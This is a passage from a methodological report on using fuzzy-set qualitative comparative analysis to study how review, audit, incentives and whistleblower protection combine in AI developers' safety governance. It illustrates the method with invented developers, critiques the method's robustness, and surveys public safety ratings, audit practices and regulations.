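| Combination | Consistency | Raw coverage | Unique coverage |
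|---|---|---|---|
| Review and incentives | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Audit and incentives | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Whole result | 0.94 | 0.89 | – |

The unique coverage figures are small because the two combinations overlap, mainly through developer 1, which has all three practices. Low coverage means that most good outcomes came about in some other way, not that the combination is wrong.

The invented developers did well when they had incentives for caution and at least one of the two checks. Incentives were not enough without a check, but either check could replace the other. Developer 4 had both checks but no strong incentives, and did badly.

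Like a controlled experiment, minimisation compares cases that differ in only one condition, but nobody assigned the conditions at random. If the developers with strong incentives were also better run, the analysis could attribute the effects of good management to incentives, just as a regression could. Adding "well run" as a fourth condition would double the rows to 16, with only eight cases to fill them. Damonte, in *Testing Joint Sufficiency Twice*, argues that a QCA result explains an outcome only if its combinations make theoretical sense, are logically valid and are empirically plausible as causes; the calculation alone cannot establish all three.

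### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the outcome does not occur without it. In that case the organisations with the outcome are a subset of those with the condition, which is the reverse of sufficiency. The two formulas therefore swap roles:

consistency of necessity = Σmin(X, Y) / ΣY

coverage of necessity = Σmin(X, Y) / ΣX

Greckhamer and colleagues recommend a consistency of at least 0.90 for necessity, which is higher than for sufficiency. They recommend testing for necessity first if there is a theoretical reason to expect it. They also recommend checking coverage, because a condition that almost every case meets will look necessary for any outcome. For example, having a computer would look necessary for a good safety outcome in any sample of AI developers.

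| Condition | Consistency of necessity | Coverage of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Review | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Audit | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Review or audit | 0.95 | 0.65 |

In the invented data, incentives count as necessary, and so does having review or audit, but neither check is necessary by itself. Coverage is lower for "review or audit" because several developers have a check without a good outcome.

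The 0.85 for incentives is also their consistency as a sufficient condition. A researcher who tested incentives alone would see them pass the 0.80 threshold and might conclude that they were enough. The truth table shows that most of this consistency comes from developers that also had a check. Developer 7 had no check and did badly.

Knowing what is sufficient for success does not reveal what is sufficient for failure. If a combination guarantees a good outcome, a developer without a good outcome lacks that combination, but a developer that lacks it may still succeed by another route, as *Analysis of sufficiency* explains. Researchers therefore run a separate analysis for the absence of the outcome. In the invented data, this analysis gives the mirror image of the original result: developers do badly if they lack incentives or lack both checks. The two results match this neatly because every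 row has an example and clearly belongs on one side, which is seldom true of real data.

### Empty rows and the three solutions

In most studies, some rows of the truth table have no cases. One standard dataset, used to study whether democracy survived between the world wars, covers 18 European countries. Its five yes/no conditions make 32 combinations, but the countries fall into only 9 of them. This is called limited diversity, and adding cases will not always fix it, because conditions such as wealth and literacy tend to occur together.

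The researcher has to decide how to treat the empty rows, and the usual software produces three solutions that treat them differently. The complex solution uses none of the empty rows. The parsimonious solution assumes that an empty row would have had the outcome whenever this makes the result simpler. The intermediate solution makes that assumption only when it also agrees with existing knowledge about which conditions help. Researchers call an assumption that agrees with this knowledge an easy counterfactual, and one that goes against it a difficult counterfactual.

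Without developers 1 and 7, the table would have no example of a developer with all three practices or with incentives alone. Only the rows for developers 2 and 3 would still pass.

| Solution | Assumed outcome with all three practices | Assumed outcome with incentives alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Not used | Not used | Incentives with exactly one check |
| Intermediate | Good | Not used | Incentives with at least one check |
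| Parsimonious | Good | Good | Incentives |

The complex solution makes a second check look harmful only because none of the remaining developers had both checks. The parsimonious solution omits the checks. The intermediate solution matches the original analysis of all eight developers. In that analysis, developer 1 did well with all three practices and developer 7 did badly with incentives alone, so the easy counterfactual was right and the difficult one was wrong. A real study could not test its counterfactuals this way, because it would have no data on those two developers.

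Conditions that appear in both the parsimonious and intermediate solutions are called core conditions, and those that appear only in the intermediate solution are called contributing conditions. Here incentives are core and the two checks are contributing. The checks have that label only because the data include no developer with incentives and no check, so the label does not show that they matter less than incentives.

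Methodologists disagree about which solution to trust. Some prefer the parsimonious one because the others are more likely to include conditions that play no part in causing the outcome. According to *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, the case for the parsimonious solution is clearest when the researcher wants to remove every redundant condition, and less clear when the researcher wants to find a combination that reliably guarantees the outcome.

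Using the intermediate solution to study whether practices reinforce or replace each other means assuming part of the answer. The solution treats the success of a developer with all three practices as an easy counterfactual because another check should do no harm. But a second check can do harm if reviewers free-ride, or if it takes two objections to stop a release. If no case has both checks, the researcher should say that their joint effect is unknown.

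### When "both present" does not mean a positive interaction

Misangyi and Acharya (2014), in *Substitutes or Complements?*, use fsQCA to study how mechanisms for controlling executives combine. They define complementarity as mutual enhancement, much as economists do. But they summarise the argument that incentives and monitoring are complements as "both must be present for effective governance". Neither idea implies the other, as the first section showed with a simple threshold for success.

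Calibration leads to the same problem. Suppose a researcher calibrates the first section's invented figures for audit and incentives into degrees of membership in the set of companies that "prevent many incidents". In the table, the strict standard has anchors at 12, 16 and 20 incidents prevented, and the lenient one at 4, 8 and 12.

| | Neither | Audit alone | Incentives alone | Both | Interaction | Sufficient at 0.80 |
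|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | | | | | | |
| Incidents prevented | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | −5 | – |
| Strict standard | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 | +0.62 | Only both together |
| Lenient standard | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.81 | Either one |
| **Complements** | | | | | | |
| Incidents prevented | 0 | 10 | 15 | 40 | +15 | – |
| Strict standard | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 | +0.67 | Only both together |
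| Lenient standard | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.81 | Either one |

Under the strict standard, only companies with both practices succeed, whether the practices are substitutes or complements. Under the lenient standard, either practice alone is enough, again for both substitutes and complements. The fsQCA result in this example therefore depends on where the researcher put the anchors, not on the interaction measured in incidents. Calculating the interaction from the calibrated scores would not help, because the S-shaped curve changes the interaction's sign in two of the four cases.

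Set logic and economics agree when the outcome is strictly yes or no, such as whether a company stopped a particular flawed release. Score success as 1 and failure as 0. If success requires both practices, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and the practices are complements. If either practice is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and they are substitutes.

Even then, two practices that appear in the same combination are not necessarily complements in every situation. Suppose a company stops a flawed release exactly when it has incentives and at least one check. Without an audit, review and incentives have an interaction of +1. With an audit, incentives are enough to stop the release even without a review, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0, or zero. Review and incentives are a sufficient combination in both situations, but they reinforce each other only when there is no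 audit.

Regression and fsQCA can use the same data. With three yes/no practices, a regression that includes every interaction reproduces the average outcome for each of the eight combinations of practices. Those averages show how the practices interact on the outcome's original scale, and an fsQCA study could report them next to its truth table.

Which answer is more useful depends on the decision. A regulator setting a minimum standard wants to know which bundles reliably meet it, which is a question about sufficiency. A developer that already has incentives and is considering an audit needs to know how many more incidents the audit would prevent. In the substitutes example, it would prevent 5 more, although fsQCA would classify both practices as essential under the strict standard.

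## What fsQCA has found about corporate governance, and how reliable it is

Of the fsQCA studies, Misangyi and Acharya's comes closest to testing how safeguards combine. They asked which sets of controls on chief executives go with high profits. They started with the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, and excluded those that had recently changed chief executive or lacked data, leaving 1,135. They measured the controls in 2005 and profits in 2006.

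### Six combinations that go with high profits

Misangyi and Acharya chose ten conditions. Two, shares and stock options, give the chief executive a financial stake in the company. Four concern the board: whether its outside directors are independent, whether they own many shares, whether the board includes another insider with a large holding (such as a founder or former chief executive), and whether the chief executive also chairs it. Two concern the other top managers: how far the chief executive's pay exceeds theirs, which may make them compete for the top job, and whether any of them owns many shares. The last two, from outside the company, are large shareholders whom managers cannot easily pressure and the threat of a takeover.

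Each condition needed anchors. A director counted as independent only if they had joined the board before the current chief executive took office and did not run another company. The crossover for board independence was 15% of seats held by such directors, because two of them on an average board of nine would have a voice. A company was fully in the set of companies with high profits if its return on assets was in the top quarter of its industry, and fully out if it was at or below the industry median.

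Ten conditions make 1,024 rows, nearly as many as there were companies. Misangyi and Acharya ignored rows with fewer than three companies, so their first analysis used 71% of the sample. They later merged three of the conditions into one, which let them use 87% of the sample, with at least seven companies in each row they used.

The final analysis found six combinations sufficient for high profits, with an overall consistency of 0.83. All six included a chief executive with a substantial stake, at least one form of monitoring inside the company and at least one outside it.

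Three of the six apply to companies where someone other than the chief executive chaired the board. In two of these, the chief executive held shares and options, independent directors owned shares, and a large outside shareholder monitored the company, supported by the threat of takeover. The third, which describes only seven companies, involves a former chief executive, founder or similar insider who kept a large shareholding and a board seat.

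In two combinations, the chief executive also chaired the board. In both, the outside pressure came from the threat of takeover, and there was no large independent-minded shareholder. In one of them, a wide pay gap among the top managers took the place of independent directors. The sixth combination applies regardless of who chaired the board, and has a large outside shareholder but no serious threat of takeover.

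Misangyi and Acharya also looked for combinations sufficient for profits that were not high, and found two. In one, the company had an independent board and a separate chair but none of the other controls. In the other, the chief executive chaired an independent board, another top manager owned many shares, and the company had no other controls. Reformers often recommend independent directors and a separate chair, yet companies with only these two controls did not earn high profits. This does not show that independent directors reduce profits, because "not high" includes average profits and the two combinations together account for just 4% of membership in that set.

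### Testing pairs of controls

Misangyi and Acharya tested whether two controls were complements or substitutes by merging them into one condition. They first required both controls, then accepted either one, and compared the coverage of the results.

| Pair of controls | Coverage if both are required | Coverage if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's shares and options | 0.15 | 0.07 |
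| Chief executive's incentives and large outside shareholders | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Chief executive's incentives and threat of takeover | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Independent directors and directors' shares | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Independent directors and large outside shareholders | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Independent directors and threat of takeover | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Independent directors and pay gap among top managers | 0.12 | 0.15 |
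| Pay gap and shares held by other top managers | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Pairs that involve the CEO's incentives fit much better when both controls are required. The best model required the CEO's shares, the CEO's options and the outside directors' shares together, and had a coverage of 0.16. Pairs of monitoring controls gave closer and more varied results, and Misangyi and Acharya concluded that these controls can be complements in some companies and substitutes in others.

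None of these figures measures an interaction. Misangyi and Acharya acknowledge that they could not test synergy itself, only whether high-profit companies had one control or both. They also set a strict standard for success, which was profits in the top quarter of an industry. In the invented example of substitutes, a strict standard made both practices necessary even though each weakened the other. If Misangyi and Acharya had used a lower standard, such as profits just above the median, either control alone might have been enough.

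Misangyi and Acharya measured ownership in dollars, which creates another difficulty. They set the crossover at $4.93 million each for the chief executive's shares and options, and counted outside directors as having a substantial stake if they held shares worth $860,000. All these values rise with the share price, and profitable companies tend to have high share prices, so several good years could have given a company all three kinds of stake by 2005. If its profits then stayed high in 2006, the stakes would seem to have produced them. The best model combines these three conditions, and Misangyi and Acharya accept that they cannot rule out reverse causation. Share prices do not explain everything, though, because they also raise the value of other managers' shares, and five of the six combinations require those managers not to have a large holding.

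A coverage of 0.16 also leaves 84% of membership in the high-profit set unexplained. Most of the profitable companies evidently became profitable in some other way, and controls on executives may have had little to do with it. The study supports the claim that incentives and monitoring tend to appear together in one group of successful companies. This is a weaker claim than saying that each makes the other more effective.

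AI developers should be especially careful with the finding about directors' shares. The outcome in the study was profit, and shares gave these directors a reason to pursue it. A director who owns shares in an AI developer would have the same reason not to delay a valuable model.

### Boards in other countries and other outcomes

García-Castro, Aguilera and Ariño (2013), in *Bundles of Firm Corporate Governance Practices*, compared companies in countries where governance mainly serves shareholders with companies in countries where it gives more weight to others, such as employees. In both groups of countries, several different bundles of practices led to high performance, and some successful bundles mixed practices from both traditions. They argue that adding practices does not always help, because each one has a cost and a company can be over-governed. A regulator that required every practice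 used by a country's best companies might therefore require more than any one of them needed.

Two other studies examine outcomes closer to safety than profit is. In *Corporate Governance Configurations and Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosure*, Dwekat, Seguí-Mas and colleagues studied 69 large European companies from 2016 to 2018. They used ten conditions describing the board and its audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting and auditors. Across the three years combined, they found three combinations that led to high social responsibility disclosure, with a consistency of 0.93 and a coverage of 0.54. All three included an independent board and an independent audit committee with an independent chair and a financial expert.

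Dwekat and colleagues' results do not support their claim that these four features are necessary for high disclosure. The three combinations have a coverage of 0.54, so almost half of the membership in the high-disclosure set lies outside them, and companies there may lack some of the four features. In addition, 94% of the companies had an independent committee chair and 85% had a financial expert, and conditions that common will appear in most combinations whether or not they matter.

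Dwekat and colleagues also found different results each year for the same companies: four combinations for 2016, two for 2017 and one for 2018. Good governance may have changed that quickly, but the method could equally be sensitive to small differences in the data. With 69 companies and 1,024 possible rows, most rows must be empty in any single year.

The measure of disclosure also overlaps with the conditions meant to explain it. It is a general score for environmental, social and governance matters, and 54 of its 178 items concern governance, including how well the company follows good practice in running its board. A company with an independent board could therefore score higher partly for having one.

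*Assessing board-level determinants of ESG-ERM implementation* (2026) is closer still, because its outcome is how fully a company has built environmental, social and governance risks into its risk management. It covers European manufacturers and finds two routes to a high level, both of which include an independent board. One adds women directors and a committee for social responsibility. The other adds directors who know the industry, and has no such committee. On this evidence, industry knowledge can take the place of a dedicated committee and a more diverse board. Companies with none of the four features had a low level of implementation.

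An AI developer could have similar alternatives, such as a formal safety committee or directors with technical expertise. But the study measures risk management by what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A social responsibility committee might improve a company's reports more than its actual risk management.

### Small changes in thresholds and scores

Every fsQCA study depends on choices that a reasonable researcher could have made differently. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner illustrate this with the set of "rich countries". The crossover could be the mean or the median income per head of all countries. In 2005, ten countries, including Hungary and Saudi Arabia, were within 10% of the mean, and twelve, including Algeria and Colombia, were within 10% of the median. Experts can put these countries in order, but they can hardly identify the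 exact income at which a country becomes rich.

Krogslund and colleagues reran three published studies many times with different settings to see how much such choices matter. One study had found that high income per head and a large elderly population were together sufficient for high welfare spending in South Korea. When they reran it with 3,000 randomly drawn pairs of consistency thresholds and varied the minimum number of cases per row, the study's three conditions produced nine different results. At one setting, the number of possible results more than doubled when they moved the crossover by up to 2.5%.

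A second study examined rapid trade reform in Latin America, using 61 cases and seven conditions. Raising its consistency threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the requirements. Krogslund and colleagues got 52 different results across all the settings they tried for this study.

These totals exaggerate the problem, because many of the random thresholds were far below anything a careful researcher would use. In the trade study, moving the crossover by up to 5% made little difference as long as the minimum threshold was above 0.50. Skaaning reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2011 after trying a few alternative settings on published studies. Krogslund and colleagues object that those settings were too few and too far apart to reveal sensitivity to small changes. A result that changes between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.77 is still worrying, because researchers could defend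 either one.

Small changes can alter the result for the eight invented developers. The original result was that developers did well with incentives and at least one check. The table shows the result after each of three small changes, first using only a consistency threshold and then also requiring a PRI of at least 0.75.

| Change | Consistency threshold only | Consistency and PRI thresholds |
|---|---|---|
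| None (consistency threshold of 0.80) | Incentives with at least one check | Incentives with at least one check |
| Consistency threshold lowered to 0.75 | Incentives alone | Incentives with at least one check |
| Developer 7's outcome raised from 0.40 to 0.47 | Incentives alone | Incentives with at least one check |
| Developer 3's outcome lowered from 0.70 to 0.67 | Incentives with at least one check | Incentives with review |

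As the previous section showed, the lower threshold admits developer 7's row unless the researcher also uses PRI. Raising developer 7's outcome has the same effect, because it increases the row's consistency to 0.81 but leaves its PRI at zero.

But the PRI threshold makes the result more sensitive to the third change. Developer 3 is the only developer with an audit and incentives but no strong review. When its outcome falls to 0.67, the PRI of its row drops from 0.80 to 0.72, and the researcher would no longer find that an audit can replace review. The original scores have one decimal place, so rounding could hide a difference of 0.03. A stricter test therefore doesn't always make a result more stable, and researchers should report results with and without it.

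Errors in the data have the same effect as changes in the settings. According to Krogslund and colleagues, Hug showed in 2013 that the yes/no version of QCA is highly sensitive to measurement error. Suppose researchers record the outcomes of eight developers as good or bad, with one developer in each row of the truth table, and each record has a 5% chance of being wrong. A single mistake changes the table and therefore the result, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. One wrong case would also affect a regression, but it would usually shift the estimates slightly instead of replacing one conclusion with another.

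### Irrelevant conditions and patterns that arise by chance

QCA's results can also include conditions that have nothing to do with the outcome. Lucas and Szatrowski reported in 2014 that this happened routinely in the yes/no version. Krogslund and colleagues tested the fuzzy version by adding a condition made of random numbers to each study. The random condition was part of a sufficient combination in 75% of 1,000 runs for the welfare study and 99% of runs for the trade study.

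For example, suppose a researcher adds a fourth condition to the data on the invented developers, such as whether a developer's name begins with a vowel. Minimisation can drop this condition only if two successful rows differ in nothing else. No such pair exists, because each combination of review, audit and incentives has just one developer. If the researcher makes no assumptions about empty rows, the vowel condition will always appear in the result.

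The parsimonious solution can drop the vowel by making assumptions about empty rows, but it can also use the vowel to replace a real condition. If the three successful developers all have a vowel and developer 7 doesn't, the shortest result is "incentives and a vowel", or "incentives and no vowel" if the pattern is reversed. In both cases, the two checks drop out of the result. If vowels are assigned by coin toss, this happens one time in eight.

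More conditions make this worse because they leave fewer cases per row. With the random condition included, the welfare study had 16 rows, while the trade study had 256 rows for its 61 cases. Misangyi and Acharya had many more cases but also ten conditions, and one of their results may be of this kind. The absence of an insider director with a large holding appears as a contributing condition in most of their combinations. They attribute this to how few companies had such a director (124 of 1,135).

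A high consistency can arise by chance even when all the conditions are sensible. *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) proposes a permutation test to estimate how likely this is. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times, which breaks any real link with the conditions, and counts how often the shuffled data give a consistency at least as high as the real data do.

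Eight outcomes can be assigned to the invented developers in 40,320 ways. "Review and incentives" has a consistency of 1.00, and 192 of these arrangements, or 0.5%, would give it the same consistency. "Audit and incentives" has a consistency of 0.93, and 3,552 arrangements, or 9%, would give it a consistency at least that high. A consistency far above the usual threshold of 0.80 can therefore be weak evidence when there are few cases.

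The researcher also has to allow for the number of combinations searched. Three conditions, each of which can be present, absent or left out, give 26 possible combinations, and ten conditions give 59,048. For three conditions, the simplest correction multiplies each probability by 26, which raises the 0.5% for "review and incentives" to about 12%. This is too strict because the combinations overlap, but making no correction would be too lenient. Braumoeller built a correction for multiple tests into the method and applied it to a study of why some protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring. Even very strong results in that study could plausibly have arisen by chance.

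A combination can pass the test even if its conditions are not complements. The shuffling breaks the link between the outcome and every condition at once, so a strong effect of incentives could make "audit and incentives" pass even if the audit added nothing. To find out whether the audit matters, the researcher has to compare developers that have both with developers that have only incentives.

### Replies to the critics and ways to check a result

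Rohlfing replied in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the critics' simulations did not carry out QCA as good researchers do. The simulations added conditions and thresholds at random, while good researchers choose conditions for theoretical reasons and return to the cases to check whether results make sense. This is a fair objection to the figure of 99%, since few researchers would include a condition they had no reason to believe in. It is less convincing about thresholds and crossovers, because even researchers who know their cases well rarely have grounds for choosing 0.75 over 0.77. People can also find a plausible explanation for a chance pattern once they have seen it.

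In *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2018), Rohlfing warned that a permutation test with few cases can easily miss a real pattern, the opposite of the mistake that worried Braumoeller. A researcher who dropped "audit and incentives" because 9% of arrangements did as well might be discarding a combination that works. If a combination fails the test, the data therefore cannot settle whether the practices have a joint effect.

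In *Often Trusted but Never (Properly) Tested* (2020), Baumgartner and Thiem argued that the earlier simulations had judged QCA by the wrong standard. They created artificial data from known causes and checked whether the method's results were true of those causes. The parsimonious solution passed, but the complex and intermediate solutions failed because they included conditions that had no effect on the outcome. They advised researchers to stop using those two solutions to identify causes. That advice would apply to Misangyi and Acharya, who report the intermediate solution.

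However, their standard allows a result to be incomplete. Without developers 1 and 7, the parsimonious solution for the invented data is "incentives", which meets the standard because incentives are part of every successful combination. But a developer that relied on this result and adopted only incentives would end up in the position of developer 7.

Krogslund and colleagues recommend that researchers show the results for all possible thresholds before using their knowledge of the cases to defend a choice. They wrote software to produce these results. Researchers should also vary the crossovers and report which parts of the result survive. In the table of changes to the invented developers, every version of the result includes incentives, but the role of the two checks varies. A careful researcher would report the finding on incentives with some confidence and treat the finding that either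 check is enough as provisional.

Using fewer conditions helps with most of these problems at once, although a condition left out may be the one that explains the result.

No check can make up for a very small sample. If a researcher studied six developers and three had a good outcome, there would be only 20 ways to choose which three. Even a combination shared by exactly those three would therefore have a 5% probability of matching the outcomes by chance. That probability would be higher for any other split of the six developers, or after allowing for the other combinations the researcher could have found.

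## What is known about developers' practices, and how a test could use it

An fsQCA of AI developers would need a record of which practices each company has. The best public records are ratings, which outside organisations compile mainly from what the companies publish. They cover review, audit and monitoring in some detail, but contain less information about staff incentives and very little about whether any of these practices prevents harm.

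### How the raters scored developers

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, weighting the indicators in each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows the scores overall and in four of the domains.

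| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
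| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. A few of its indicators also do not measure safety practices. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the index does not suit its way of developing them. The objection is reasonable for monitoring, because a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, but it does not explain why a company would have no published safety framework.

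A narrower rating covers only those frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

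Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not independent. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, although its own experts assigned the grades. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, and note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

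### Review, audit and monitoring at named developers

The index's detailed evidence is more useful than its grades for studying how practices interact, because it covers each practice separately. The table covers the five developers in the index that have published a framework.

| Developer | Board's power over releases | Audit in the framework | Outside testers of the model examined | Monitoring of models used inside the company |
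|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Must approve some risk reports | Outside review of procedures about once a year | UK AI Security Institute | Has promised to log and analyse all critical development work |
| OpenAI | A committee can reverse decisions | Outside audits of security controls | Five named organisations and other testers | An AI monitor reviews standard coding agents |
| Google DeepMind | No risk committee named | None described | Three companies | Will add safeguards if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
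| Meta | Oversees compliance, powers over releases not stated | None described | Eight companies | Will report on risks from internal use |
| xAI | No oversight body identified | None described | Not specified | No public plan |

Audit is the weakest of these practices. The Future of Life Institute found no mention at the nine companies of outside experts checking a developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's yearly review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated scored zero for involving internal audit. However, a framework may omit an internal audit unit that exists. Google DeepMind's framework describes none, but Schuett found that its parent company, Alphabet, seems to have one.

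Outside testing is more common, but developers control much of it. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind also pays its testers. OpenAI also told the institute that pre-release test results are confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication, and that OpenAI makes the final decision on what appears in its own report on a model.

The timing of outside tests affects how far they can replace monitoring. OpenAI disclosed that its outside testers finished only after many people inside the company were already using the model. During that period, only monitoring could catch a problem as it happened, so the tests could not substitute for it. If the tests had finished before internal use began, they might have caught some of the same problems earlier, and the two would have been closer substitutes.

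### How much an audit can establish

Two audits may differ greatly in what the auditors could see, so counting audits is a poor way to compare developers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and has them assess risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

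The levels suggest that audit and whistleblower protection may be complements now and become substitutes as audits improve. An auditor at level 1 depends on what the company chooses to show, so a protected employee who reveals what is missing could make the audit much more effective. An auditor at level 4 would discover a deception without that help, so the protection would add less. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to record an audit's level as well as whether one took place.

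Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors define their own criteria, disclose financial ties, and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. Like the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues designed in 2025, this is a proposal for what companies should do, and it includes no data on whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

### Whistleblower protection, exit agreements and pay

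The ratings cover incentives mainly through whistleblower policies. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, giving zero where it had no information.

| Developer | Average | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Checks on the system | AI-specific terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
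| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their full policies on reporting concerns. The leading companies score well on how to report a concern but badly on what happens afterwards. All nine companies score zero for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation and for having an outsider certify that the system works. Audit could reinforce an incentive mechanism in this case, since employees have more reason to trust a reporting channel that someone independent has checked.

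A company with a good score may still treat people who speak out badly. The index's reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. In the clearest case, Meta had an arbitrator bar a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of an agreement not to disparage Meta. Other cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company gave sexual discrimination as its reason, and the order of events does not show whether that or the executive's opposition led to the dismissal.

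The best-known dispute about such terms was over OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024 former employees and others objected to clauses that restricted criticism of the company and to clauses that could take away departing staff's shares. The dispute led to a campaign that June for a "right to warn", and in July Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. Anthropic and Google now score 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0 for stating that such clauses cannot prevent reports about safety. The threat of losing shares makes escalation less likely in the earlier chain of detection, escalation and action, so better testing prevents less harm at a company that makes such threats.

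None of the index's 37 indicators measures whether anyone's pay depends on safety. This is a serious gap here, because most of the economic models and several of the experiments are about pay. A company with an excellent whistleblower policy could give its managers large bonuses for shipping early without changing its score.

### Are developers that are strong on one practice strong on the others?

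At the level of whole companies, developers that test their models more thoroughly tend to have better policies for protecting staff who report problems. Converting the index's risk assessment grades to points gives a correlation of 0.97 with the whistleblower scores across the nine developers.

This is the pattern that the adoption test looks for, but it is weak evidence of complementarity. The correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which do fairly well on both measures, and the other five companies, which do badly on both. These groups differ in many ways besides any belief that testing and whistleblower protection reinforce each other. The four leaders disclose more, and a company that discloses nothing gets a low score on everything. They may also have more money for safety, face more pressure from American and European lawmakers,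 or be better run, as some firms are in Athey and Stern's model.

The pattern is also less consistent within the leading group. OpenAI has a board committee with the power to reverse decisions and uses many outside testers. Anthropic has a better whistleblower policy and a broader outside review, but named only one outside tester for the model in the index. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best framework score on every criterion would score 54%. The highest actual score was 34%, so the best practices are spread across several companies. If all of these practices were strong complements, and managers knew it, the leading company would probably have adopted more of them together.

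### What laws and pledges require

New rules will make some of these practices more common, which may improve safety but will make their effects harder to study. The table summarises four sets of rules, drawing on the Future of Life Institute for the European code and the two state laws.

| | Governance | Audit | Outside testing | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A board committee or other independent body oversees the largest risks | Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance | Required, with exceptions | Good practice includes no retaliation and yearly reminders of the policy |
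| California's SB 53 | Developer must describe its internal governance | None | Developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Protection and an anonymous channel |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California |
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee | External auditor or evaluator | May be part of the audit | None |

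The European code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The White House accord is not binding. Illinois has the strictest audit rule. A large developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, may not tie the auditor's fee to the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

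Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so what they can find depends on what the developer promised in it. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", and no auditor could show that a company had broken such a promise. Specific commitments and audits are therefore complements. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which could discourage developers from making specific commitments.

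Once every developer must have a practice, researchers can no longer compare developers with and without it. Outside audits may quickly go from rare to universal among large developers. No company in the index currently has an independent review of its dangerous-capability tests, but from 2028 every large developer covered by the Illinois law will need a yearly audit. Before then, researchers can compare developers with and without audits only if some start early, and those may be the most careful companies anyway. Once audits are required, researchers will have to compare deeper audits with shallower ones.

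### Four conditions for an fsQCA of developers

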